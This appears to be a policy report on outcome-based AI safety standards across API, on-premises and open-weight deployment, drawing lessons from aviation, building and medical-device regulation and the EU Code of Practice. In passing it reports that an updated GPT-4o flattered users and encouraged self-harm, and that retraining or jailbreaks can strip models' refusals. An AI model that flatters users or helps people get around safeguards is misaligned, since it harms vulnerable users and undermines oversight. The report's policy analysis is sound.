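# Outcome-based safety standards for open-weight, API and on-premises AI models

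## What would an outcome-based standard ask of AI developers?

An outcome-based AI safety standard limits the risk that may remain after a developer has done its safety work, and lets the developer choose how to meet that limit. AI companies now do much of their safety work while people are using the model, by screening requests, checking who their customers are and suspending accounts. Those measures depend on the company running the model on its own machines. Some companies instead install a model in a customer's data centre, and others publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Outcome-based standards are a proposed way to hold all these developers to the same level of safety even though they can't all use the same tools.

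A company can meet a demand to monitor users for attempts to build weapons if it serves its model through an API (application programming interface), because every request from a customer's software passes through the company's servers. According to its *Enterprise Data Commitments*, Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, logs prompts and outputs on its hosted platform, lets its safety staff read them if it detects possible misuse, and normally deletes the logs after 30 days. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) adds that the company revokes access from accounts that abuse its systems.

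Cohere also installs its models on machines that customers control, where it receives no prompts or outputs. If the contract provides for it, Cohere may get some usage data, such as how often people use the model and how much text they send, but it can't tell from this whether a question was about vaccines or weapons. Its framework makes private customers responsible for their own monitoring. An on-premises supplier therefore meets the demand only in part, and relies on its customers to do so.

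A developer that publishes its weights cannot meet an outcome-based standard, because people run their copies wherever they like and the developer doesn't see what they type. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) includes this loss of central monitoring among the defining difficulties of open-weight models, along with the fact that they are easy to modify and impossible to recall.

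People who write safety frameworks have already faced this problem. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, an AI governance social enterprise, publish a general risk framework whose measures for mid-level risks rely on identity checks, restrictions on what passes through the API, and oversight of where the model runs. All three work only if the developer controls the interface. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, largely to replace these measures.

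### Three deployment models, and the cases between them

A deployment model is the way a developer makes a model available. In API deployment, the developer runs the model on servers it controls and users send requests to it. This includes chat websites, since the weights stay with the developer. In on-premises deployment, the model runs under contract on machines the customer controls, either in the customer's building or rented in a private cloud, and the developer does not release the weights publicly. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer may still keep the training data and code private, which is why Tse and colleagues avoid calling most such models "open source".

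Downloading a model is easier than running it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least $200,000 of graphics processors even when compressed. Many people therefore use open-weight models through third-party hosts, companies that run the models on their own servers and sell access. These hosts, unlike the original developer, can filter requests and ban users much as an API developer can. But a banned user can switch to another host or rent machines to run the model.

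Gated download is another intermediate case, in which the developer gives the weights only to people it has vetted. Z.AI combined gating with a staged release for GLM-5.3. The company says it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A download gate works only at the handover, after which the developer relies on the recipient to keep the copy private.

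The most isolated form of on-premises deployment is the air-gapped appliance, a machine with no outside network connection. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes one that runs on the customer's site and needs no connection to Google's cloud. Cirrascale, a cloud company that supplies such installations, announced in April 2026 that customers could run Google's Gemini models on them. A supplier with no live connection to its product knows only about the misuse that the customer chooses to report.

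### Which safeguards each developer can use

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model. In the table, "available" means the developer can apply the measure and keep it in force without the user's cooperation. "Partly" means it works only if the customer cooperates, or only against some users. Neither mark measures how strong a safeguard is, since users also find ways around the safeguards on models behind an API.

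| Safeguard | API | On-premises | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Available | Available | Available |
| Refusal training | Available | Partly: customers may be able to retrain the model | Partly: anyone can retrain the model |
| Input and output filters | Available | Partly: the customer runs them | Partly: users can switch them off |
| Identity checks | Available | Partly: the supplier knows the customer, the customer knows its staff | Unavailable |
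| Usage monitoring | Available | Partly: the customer does it | Unavailable |
| Account bans | Available | Partly: the customer bans users, the supplier can end the contract | Unavailable |
| Patching | Available | Partly: the customer must install the update | Partly: users may ignore the new version |
| Withdrawal | Available | Partly: depends on contract and connection | Unavailable |
| Weight security | Available | Partly: hardware protection on the customer's site | Unavailable |

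Training-data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the text a model learns from, is the only safeguard fully available to every developer. It happens before the weights exist, so it leaves no hidden ability for a later user to switch back on, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Refusal training, which teaches a finished model to turn down harmful requests, travels with the weights but is fragile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo even current tamper-resistant methods within minutes. Filters shipped alongside open weights are even easier to remove, but the institute still recommends them because they catch accidents and stop unskilled users.

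The on-premises column varies the most. When someone finds a vulnerability, Cohere sends customers updated software containers, and the fix takes effect when the customer installs it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, Google protects model weights on customers' sites with encrypted virtual machines and remote attestation, which checks that the hardware is running the approved software. Measures like these can keep a customer from copying the weights without letting the supplier see what the customer asks the model.

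An API developer can also give up safeguards. Cohere offers approved customers "zero data retention", under which it logs no prompts or outputs, and it acknowledges that it cannot then monitor for misuse in the same way. It asks those customers for extra commitments about their use. Serving a model through an API lets a developer apply safeguards, but a regulator would still have to find out which ones it uses.

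Some developers treat the choice of deployment model itself as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) limits the US military to a cloud service and excludes models on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field. OpenAI says this is because a cloud service lets it run and update its own classifiers and check for itself that the military respects the agreed limits. This is OpenAI's account of its own contract, but the reasoning matches the table, where monitoring and patching stay with whoever runs the machines.

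Open-weight, API and on-premises models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it serves from its own machines, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in this way. A developer can take the files down, which slows their spread, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Mistral AI, a French developer, released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to remove files from. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in July 2026 that after an open release, the developer's options to detect misuse, improve safeguards,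 control access and withdraw the model are "lost permanently".

According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), large or heavily used models tend to need commercial data centres, where takedown requests are more likely to work than on a private computer. That may limit how widely people use a dangerous model, but it would not restore the developer's control over it.

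### Practices, procedures and results

A safety rule can take three forms. A prescriptive standard names the practice to carry out. For biological misuse it might read:

> The developer shall screen every prompt and output for help with making or spreading a dangerous pathogen, and shall suspend any account repeatedly used to seek such help.

An inspector can check compliance without knowing how much risk remains. An open-weight developer cannot comply at all, however harmless its model.

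A process standard requires the developer to assess and manage risk by its own documented procedure:

> The developer shall document how its model could help someone make a biological weapon, test for that ability before release, set acceptance criteria, and record why the model meets them.

Acceptance criteria are the developer's stated conditions for accepting a risk. Every kind of developer can follow a rule that requires them, but two developers who follow it faithfully may accept very different amounts of risk.

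An outcome-based standard states the result to reach and leaves the means open:

> If people without specialist training attempt to make a biological weapon, the model shall raise their chance of success by no more than one in a thousand on average. This limit applies for three years after release and covers any modified version of the model that such people could obtain. The developer shall show with 95% confidence that the model meets the limit.

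The numbers are invented, and a real rule would need better ones. The rule doesn't require filters, accounts or logs, so an open-weight developer could in principle satisfy it by training a model with too little knowledge of biology to help. Actual rulebooks often mix the three forms, as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does.

### Residual risk and uplift

An outcome-based standard depends mainly on two quantities, uplift and residual risk. Uplift is how much having the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If 1 in 1,000 attempts would succeed without the model and 21 in 1,000 with it, the uplift is 2 percentage points. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. It depends on uplift, how many people try, how many of them get past the safeguards, and how much harm a success would cause.

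This hypothetical example assumes that 1,000 people a year would attempt a certain attack, and that anyone the safeguards stop continues without the model's help. Multiplying across each row gives the number of extra successful attacks due to the model.

| Deployment | People who try with the model | Share who get past safeguards | Uplift for those who do | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
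| API, capable model | 1,000 | 5% | 2 points | 1 |
| On-premises, same model | 50 | 100% | 2 points | 1 |
| Open-weight, filtered training data | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 point | 1 |

The API developer reaches its figure through filters and bans. The on-premises supplier reaches its figure because only 50 people can use the model through its customers, and the open-weight developer because of what its model never learned. If a success is equally harmful in each case, all three leave the same residual risk. Different means are equivalent in this sense if they leave risk at or below the same stated level.

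Tse and colleagues argue that a developer must assess an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through further training, but can assess an API model as the provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. The open-weight uplift figure of 0.1 point in the bottom row therefore has to hold for the worst modified version that people could obtain. A test of the model as released could give a much lower figure and show little about the uplift from modified versions.

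### What an equivalence standard must fix

Before anyone can call two deployments equivalent, the standard has to specify which harm it covers, how much risk it allows over what period, and with what confidence the developer must show that the risk stays within that limit.

The standard must specify the harm, because a developer may match its rivals on one danger and fall short on another. For example, data filtering has reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in several experiments, but Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely linked, as in offensive and defensive hacking. The standard must also specify who is trying to cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run what others have built, from skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with the resources of an AI company.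 A model that gives a professional laboratory nothing new may still help a novice a great deal. These groups also affect one another, since a professional team can remove the safeguards from an open model and publish the result for everyone else.

A regulator setting a risk limit must choose the unit in which to measure it. The sample rule above caps the average uplift per person at one in a thousand, or 0.1 percentage points. In the made-up case, the API and open-weight deployments sit exactly at that cap, while the on-premises deployment is at 2 points, 20 times the cap. Yet the on-premises deployment adds no more successes a year than the others, so it would pass any cap on yearly successes that they pass. A regulator must also decide whether to limit total risk or only marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with a stated baseline such as existing models.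 A limit on each release may not contain the combined risk, because small increases can add up across many releases.

A model's risk can change after release. An API developer that discovers a new way round its filters can patch them the same week. An open-weight developer can't change the weights it has already published, and methods for modifying them keep improving, so it has to forecast the attacks of later years. Changes outside the model also affect its risk, and sometimes reduce it. For example, the same model becomes less dangerous if companies that synthesise DNA begin to screen their orders. A standard based only on a model's risk at release won't account for either kind of change.

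Confidence matters because every number in such a calculation is an estimate. Tse and colleagues argue that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled API, chiefly because nobody knows how long the built-in safeguards will last. Suppose the limit is three extra successes a year, and two developers each estimate one for their own model. The API developer's plausible range is 0.5 to 2, and the open-weight developer's is nearly 0 to 6. If the standard applies the limit to the central estimate, both pass. If it requires the top of the range to fall below the limit, only the API developer passes, and the open-weight developer must either lower the risk further or find better evidence about it.

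## What happened when other industries let firms choose their own means?

For decades, regulators in fields from air pollution to house building have set required results and let firms choose how to achieve them. Scholars call this performance-based regulation, another name for outcome-based standards. The usual example is an emissions limit, which requires a factory to keep its pollution below a stated level but lets it do so by fitting a filter or changing its fuel.

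*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies. Several participants thought performance standards were probably better than prescriptive ones in the vast majority of situations, but they and others recognised that there was little evidence for this. Fifteen years later, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) still called the reasons for using them "largely theoretical and conjectural". Evidence of how such rules work in practice comes mostly from case studies.

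### When regulating by results works

Many of the workshop's participants agreed that performance standards work well when a regulator can measure and verify the result. A monitor in a smokestack, for example, records actual emissions. Meltdowns are so rare that nobody can directly measure how safe a nuclear plant is against them, so the operator has to predict its safety with a model and the regulator has to judge the model. Such models leave out some scenarios and depend on assumptions, such as how people will react to a fire alarm. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm presents its data so that its plan looks safe, although a disinterested reader would find problems. Others worried that regulators without the training to check a complex model would accept the firm's analysis too readily.

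The wording of the rule also matters. A rule might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the second version with a tape measure, but it gives the railway less freedom.

Firms can also meet a measurable target in ways that defeat its purpose. Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes how US regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines. Manufacturers complied, but the containers were so hard to open that many adults left them open, which put children at risk again. Early air-bag rules relied on crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. An AI uplift test that recruited only novices would have a similar gap, because it wouldn't measure how much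 the model helps a skilled team.

Some firms cheat. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concluded that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

A regulator must also be willing to say how much harm is acceptable. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, cites a survey of officials who help write US building codes, in which only 20% felt comfortable specifying a number for acceptable loss of life. Prescriptive rules let officials avoid specifying an acceptable level of harm, but they don't remove the risk. Several people at the 2002 workshop said such rules could be a "fig leaf", because perhaps nobody has examined how much safety the required equipment provides.

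Regulators can also combine the two approaches with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use a different design from the one prescribed if it shows that its design performs just as well. US aviation has used this method for decades.

### Aviation: a named judge and a reference design

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve an aircraft design that breaks a safety rule if the breach is "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) sets out who does what.

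The manufacturer asks for the finding and supplies the data. The FAA office handling the project records the manufacturer's position and the FAA's response in an issue paper. A second FAA office, responsible for policy on that type of aircraft, compares the paper with similar ones from other projects and must approve the finding before the FAA can approve the design. The FAA then publishes a memorandum that identifies the rule, describes the compensating features, explains why they are enough and records what the operator must maintain for the finding to stay valid.

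The FAA accepted a Boeing 787 design that departed from a rule on where to put the lever for the wing flaps, the panels that extend for take-off and landing. The rule required the lever to sit behind the throttles, but Boeing put it to their right. In its *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006), the FAA reasoned that the rule existed to stop pilots from grabbing the wrong control. Boeing's layout separated the levers sideways instead of front to back, and a pilot had to lift the flap lever before moving it, which the throttles didn't require. Seven earlier Boeing models with the same or a similar layout had flown more than 480 million hours with no reported problems from the position of the levers.

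A year earlier, the FAA had conditionally allowed Boeing to equip the 787 with escape slides similar to those on its 777, which might take longer to inflate than the required six seconds from the start of deployment. According to the FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005), the door and slide together had to be ready within ten seconds of someone operating the door, and Boeing had to demonstrate this in repeated tests. The ordinary rule allowed ten seconds just to open the door, so a slow door followed by a six-second slide could have complied and still taken longer than the 787's design was allowed to.

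In both decisions, a named official signed the finding, and he could compare Boeing's proposal with a rule whose purpose he understood and with aircraft already in service. An AI standard would also need a judge and a reference design. If a developer claimed that filtering its training data made up for its inability to monitor users, some office would need the power to reject the claim. It would also need a reference deployment for comparison, such as a particular model behind an API with a specified set of safeguards.

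The standard would also have to specify how strong the developer's proof must be. The US rule for commercial space launches, *Equivalent level of safety* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), requires applicants to show "clearly and convincingly" that their alternative provides an equivalent level of safety, and it doesn't allow alternatives to some requirements. An AI standard could likewise let developers replace a safeguard but not the risk limit.

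A system that lets firms choose their own means depends on how closely the regulator examines their evidence. The FAA delegates some certification work to outside organisations. In *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"*, unions at the FAA warned that a planned reorganisation would take the agency's engineers out of the critical path of certification. The unions had an interest in keeping that work for their members, but an AI regulator would face the same choice about how much to leave to the companies it oversees.

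### New Zealand: leaks that appeared too late

New Zealand gave its builders much more freedom. A 1986 review had found its building controls inefficient and expensive to comply with, and the Building Act 1991 replaced them with a code based on objectives. Building CodeHub's *Building Code Clause E2* summarises the version of the moisture clause in force since 2007, which requires "adequate resistance to penetration by, and the accumulation of, moisture from the outside". Builders can follow the worked examples in an official document called an Acceptable Solution, or use another method that meets the clause. BRANZ, a building research organisation, noted in *E2 and E2/AS1* (2010) that people in the industry often misunderstood the difference between the clause and the examples.

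The 1991 Act let either the local council or a private certifier confirm that a building met the code, and councils had to accept the private certificates. It did not specify any inspections during construction. Builders began using cheaper wall systems, including panels and synthetic stucco that gave houses a seamless exterior.

A leaking wall can look sound when the builder hands over the house, even as water rots the frame behind the cladding. According to May, neither councils nor private certifiers could judge how the new claddings would perform, and the national authority gave them little guidance. Developers could choose a lenient council or go to a private certifier, and May describes the result as "a race to the bottom" in approval standards.

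Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but the Building Industry Authority, which oversaw the code, did not appoint a group to investigate until February 2002. That group's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) estimated that 6,000 to 12,000 homes might fail, at a cost of NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. A later government paper, which the NZ Herald reported, raised the estimate to 15,000 homes and about NZ$1 billion.

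In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers studied the scale and cost of New Zealand's leaky homes problem. A ministerial release on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, called the study the first comprehensive research on the subject. Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry* reports that the firm put the number of affected homes between 22,000 and 89,000. Its consensus figure was 42,000 homes, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion including repairs and transaction costs. RNZ's *Leaky homes plan on the way* (2009) reports that six weeks before the news broke, the responsible minister was using a figure of NZ$3.6 billion.

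By then it was too late for many owners to recover their money. The NZ Herald reported that about 9,000 homes had passed the ten-year limit on legal liability. Some large builders had already gone into receivership, and insurers had stopped covering certifiers. Holding firms responsible for results does little good if the firms no longer exist when the results become known.

Performance-based rules didn't cause New Zealand's leaks on their own. May notes that similar claddings failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver stopped their use until Canada updated its code requirements, while New Zealand let the problem grow into a crisis. May blames weak checking, and both official inquiries he cites supported keeping a performance-based code. Even so, the authority moved towards more detailed instructions, announcing new requirements in *Advancement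 in Combating Leaky Building Problem* (2004) that defined good practice in design and construction.

The developer of an open-weight AI model may likewise publish it believing it poses little risk, and discover the mistake after thousands of people have copied it. A regulator that waits for harm before judging the developer's methods would repeat New Zealand's error, so an outcome-based standard also needs checks that can find problems before release.

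### Medical devices: drift by repeated comparison

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one legally on the market, called the predicate (FDA, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*). More than 3,000 devices a year enter the market this way, according to RAPS (2023), a professional association for regulatory specialists.

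The predicate may itself have been approved by comparison with an earlier device, in a chain going back many generations. Suppose a regulator accepts a new device if its failure rate is no more than 5% above its predicate's. If ten generations each use the full allowance, the last device fails 63% more often than the original, although every comparison passed. The trade press calls this drift "device creep", as in Medtech Insight's *Recall Chances Higher For 510(k) Devices With Recalled Predicates, Studies Show*.

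A manufacturer can even use a predicate that proved dangerous. The cardiologist Harlan Krumholz told the Yale Daily News (2023) that a device can still serve as a predicate if the company withdrew it from the market, though not if the FDA removed it.

Krumholz was on the team, led by Kushal Kadakia of Harvard, that wrote *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023). The study examined 156 devices that had undergone a Class I recall, the most serious type, between 2017 and 2021. The team could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of those devices had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. In turn, 104 of the 156 recalled devices had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Devices descended from a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to undergo a Class I recall as matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

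A larger study found a much weaker link. Alexander Everhart, also of Harvard, and his colleagues examined 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% later had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Devices whose predicates had ongoing recalls were 14% more likely to be recalled, according to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. MedTech Dive reported that the risk was 81.2% above average for devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. The two teams counted different kinds of recall and used different comparisons, which may explain much of the gap between their results.

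The FDA disputed the criticism, saying in a statement that it acts against devices that rely on a recalled predicate if the manufacturer hasn't fixed the original fault, and that it may refuse to clear them.

Recall counts don't measure how far a design has moved from its early predicates, so these studies are better evidence of inherited faults than of gradual drift. Everhart's team also found that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls. One possible reason is that people have had more time to find the faults in a device that has been used for many years, which would make it a safer standard for comparison than a newer one.

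An AI regulator could limit drift by comparing every new model with the same dated reference, instead of with the last model it accepted. Drift is also a concern with the EU Code of Practice's test for a "similarly safe or safer model". A fixed reference would still need occasional revision. The FAA, for example, revised its rule on evacuation slides to cut the permitted inflation time from ten seconds to six.

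### AI has fewer failures to learn from

All three comparisons with AI are weakest on data. Boeing had 480 million flying hours to draw on, and the device researchers had thousands of recalls. AI companies have records of misuse, but no comparable history of attempted biological attacks that would show how often a model's help decides whether an attack succeeds. Like a nuclear plant's operator, they have to predict the worst outcomes without being able to observe them.

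AI models also change faster than aircraft or houses. Developers replace their leading models within months, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model into something its developer never tested. A participant at the workshop described a milder version of this problem, in which a sprinkler system may stop being adequate when the owner changes how the building is used. Unlike the rain that a wall has to keep out, people who want to misuse a model keep trying new ways around its safeguards.

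Prescribing the safeguards would not solve this. Coglianese and colleagues report the view that design standards may be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology works well. The risk from open-weight AI may be high, but its built-in safeguards don't work well as long as retraining can so easily undo them.

US meat inspection shows one way to regulate before good data exist. Since 1997 plants have had to identify where contamination could enter and control those points. This approach, which Coglianese and Lazer describe in *Management-Based Regulation*, corresponds to a process standard for AI. Regulators also set an enforceable limit for *Salmonella* because they had the science to do so. They lacked it for *E. coli*, so they required plants to test and checked that they did, but did not enforce limits on the results. An AI regulator could likewise require every developer to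 measure and report uplift before enforcing a limit. However, inspectors failed to act on repeated problems at a ConAgra beef plant from January 2001 until summer 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat.

Nuclear regulators can count unexpected reactor shutdowns as an early warning sign and step in before an accident, because frequent shutdowns may mean a reactor is in trouble even if none is dangerous in itself. For AI, the equivalent might be how often testers get past a company's filters, or how much retraining it takes to remove a model's refusals. A regulator could track both without waiting for an attack, but would still have to estimate how they relate to real harm. May adds that risk-based methods make it extremely difficult to gauge whether a nuclear plant's security is adequate, and security, like AI misuse, depends on what determined attackers will try.

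## How much freedom of means does the EU Code of Practice give?

The European Union's AI Act places a few broad duties on developers of the most capable models and lets them choose how to show that they comply. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one detailed way to do so. The Code gives developers considerable freedom to choose safeguards but much less freedom over procedure. It also lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so it does not require API, on-premises and open-weight models to meet the same level of safety.

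### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 55 of the Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm linked to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the model's weights.

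Developers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice, or a European harmonised standard once one exists. Those who do neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text of Article 55 on the Future of Life Institute's website.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, which installs models on customers' machines, and Mistral AI, which has published open weights.

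xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security. The Commission says xAI must therefore use alternative adequate means to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. A developer can thus accept part of the Code and take another route for the rest. xAI has made the same safety commitments as the other signatories, so it is not yet an example of alternative means for safety. A company such as Meta, which refused to sign, would have to use alternative means to show that any model with systemic risk meets the Act's safety rules.

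Proving compliance by methods other than the Code is harder, because the Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. But the Code states that following it is "not conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could still face questions.

Article 55 does not define "adequate". A developer could in principle skip the Code's procedures and argue from results alone, with evidence that its model adds almost no risk. The Commission would then need a basis for comparison, and the obvious one is what signatories do under the Code. So even if an open-weight developer declined to sign, the Commission might still judge it by the Code's procedures.

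### Safeguards that suit the release

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, with Samwald, Bengio and colleagues writing the Safety and Security chapter. The chapter contains ten commitments, most of them divided into more specific measures.

Measure 5.1 requires signatories to adopt "appropriate" safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as retraining and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Signatories must take into account how they release and distribute the model. Examples of safeguards in the measure include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving other companies tools to reduce the risk. Another is staged access, which can mean holding back the weights at first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

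None of the examples is compulsory, so an API developer can rely mainly on filters and account checks, while an open-weight developer can rely on what it kept out of the training data. This freedom removes the problem with the sample prescriptive rule in the first section, which an open-weight developer could not follow.

The robustness condition is still harder for some developers to meet than for others. If an API developer doesn't let customers retrain its model, its safeguards have to withstand only what people can try through its interface, while an open-weight developer has to plan for anyone with a copy of the model and some computing power. Refusal training alone would be hard to defend as robust enough for open weights, because users can easily undo it. The heavier burden on open-weight developers seems fair if the aim is to leave the same risk, since their safeguards face stronger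 attacks.

### Security: another measure for the same objective

The chapter's most precise equivalence clause concerns security, meaning the protection of model weights from theft and unauthorised access. Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with a measure for achieving it. For example, a company must be able to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the listed measure is a secure internal register of the devices and places that hold them. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

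An on-premises supplier may well need this clause. One objective in the appendix is to prevent unauthorised people from physically reaching the machines that hold the weights. The listed measure is to admit only the staff who need access and to inspect the site regularly. A supplier doesn't control who enters its customer's data centre, but it could write access limits into the contract and send an auditor to check compliance.

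A supplier would find it harder to substitute encryption for physical security. Encryption might make a stolen machine useless to the thief, but it doesn't keep anyone away from the machine, and the appendix treats it as a way to meet separate objectives. Measure 6.2 lets a supplier change how it meets each objective, one at a time. A standard that limited the overall risk of theft would also let it make up for weak physical security with strong encryption.

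The chapter's security measures also come closest to setting a common level of protection. Measure 6.1 lets each signatory define the attackers it intends to withstand, but the list must include "non-state external threats". The Code describes these as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. Two companies can use different defences against such a team, and an outside tester could try to break into both.

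The Code's clause on alternative security measures offers little to open-weight developers, because the security commitment ends when the developer makes the weights public or securely deletes them. The clause helps these developers only before release, but it helps on-premises suppliers for as long as their customers hold copies.

The procedure is also weaker than the FAA's. The FAA has to approve an equivalent design before the aircraft can enter service. Under the Code, the developer chooses the alternative, writes the justification, and sends it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. If the AI Office then objected, an API developer could still change its safeguards, but people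 would already have copied an open-weight model.

### Recital (f) and the limits of its promise

Recital (f) contains the Code's most general statement about equivalence. Signatories recognise that if a developer shows that another method produces "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently, that method advances the state of the art and deserves consideration for wider use.

The efficiency condition suits an API company that has found a cheaper filter, but it fits open-weight developers badly because they need a substitute for monitoring even if it isn't cheaper. Filtering the training data once may cost less than monitoring users for years. If it cost more and left the same risk, the recital's wording would not cover it.

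A recital also guides how people read the Code but does not create a commitment. This recital does not state that an equivalent method counts as compliance with a particular measure.

Other passages give the recital some practical effect. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" broadly enough to include innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Under recital (i), readers should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A developer could cite both passages to argue that its new safeguard is appropriate under Measure 5.1. It would need to record its reasons, because Measure 10.1 lets the AI Office request the justification for any innovative method a signatory relies on. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the AI Office accepting this interpretation.

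Recital (a) allows a different kind of exception. It states that signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. This could help a developer whose model plainly lacks a dangerous ability, but it would rarely help one with a highly capable open-weight model, who cannot be sure what abilities later retraining will bring out.

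### What every signatory has to do

The Code is much stricter about how developers assess and report risk. The table lists the main duties and the choices left to developers.

| Duty | What the Code fixes | What the signatory chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | State-of-the-art tests that draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could | The kind of test, from question sets to studies of human uplift |
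| Outside evaluation | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already accepted and for failed searches | The evaluators |
| Risk estimate | Probability and severity for each systemic risk | Numbers, a score, or a word such as "moderate" |
| Model Report | Detailed reasons why the risk is acceptable, and when those reasons would stop holding | The argument and the evidence for it |
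| Monitoring after release | Continued collection of information about the model's abilities and effects | Methods, from user feedback to watching public forums |
| Incident reporting | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Almost nothing |

A developer whose safeguards left less risk than any competitor's would still have to commission the evaluations and write the report. This is reasonable, because nobody can observe the risk directly and these procedures produce the evidence about it. But it means the Code's freedom of means applies mostly to reducing risk and only partly to measuring it.

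Every kind of developer can carry out these procedures, but some will learn more from them than others. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. An API developer may discover this in its own logs. An open-weight developer is more likely to hear of it from a victim, a researcher or the press, so the Code calls for signatories to look through media reports, police reports and incident databases. Two developers could therefore both meet the ten-day deadline for reporting a death, even if one learned of it months after the other.

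Outside evaluation can be easier for open-weight developers. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. An API company has to arrange special access to that version and protect it from theft. Under the Code, publishing the weights counts as one way to provide access, and researchers with the weights can remove many safeguards themselves.

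In the Model Report, the developer must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This comparison would help anyone designing an outcome-based standard. For an API model, the gap between the two shows how much the company relies on filters and refusals. For an open-weight model, much of that gap may disappear once users retrain their copies. At present, a developer may give the risk as a probability, a cost in euros or a single word. If the AI Office received these comparisons in a common format, it could start to compare different deployments.

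### Each developer sets its own limit

Commitment 4 sets the rules on acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory writes acceptance criteria for every systemic risk it has identified and explains why a model that meets them is acceptably safe. Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to go ahead only if the model meets those criteria. If it doesn't, the signatory has to add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again.

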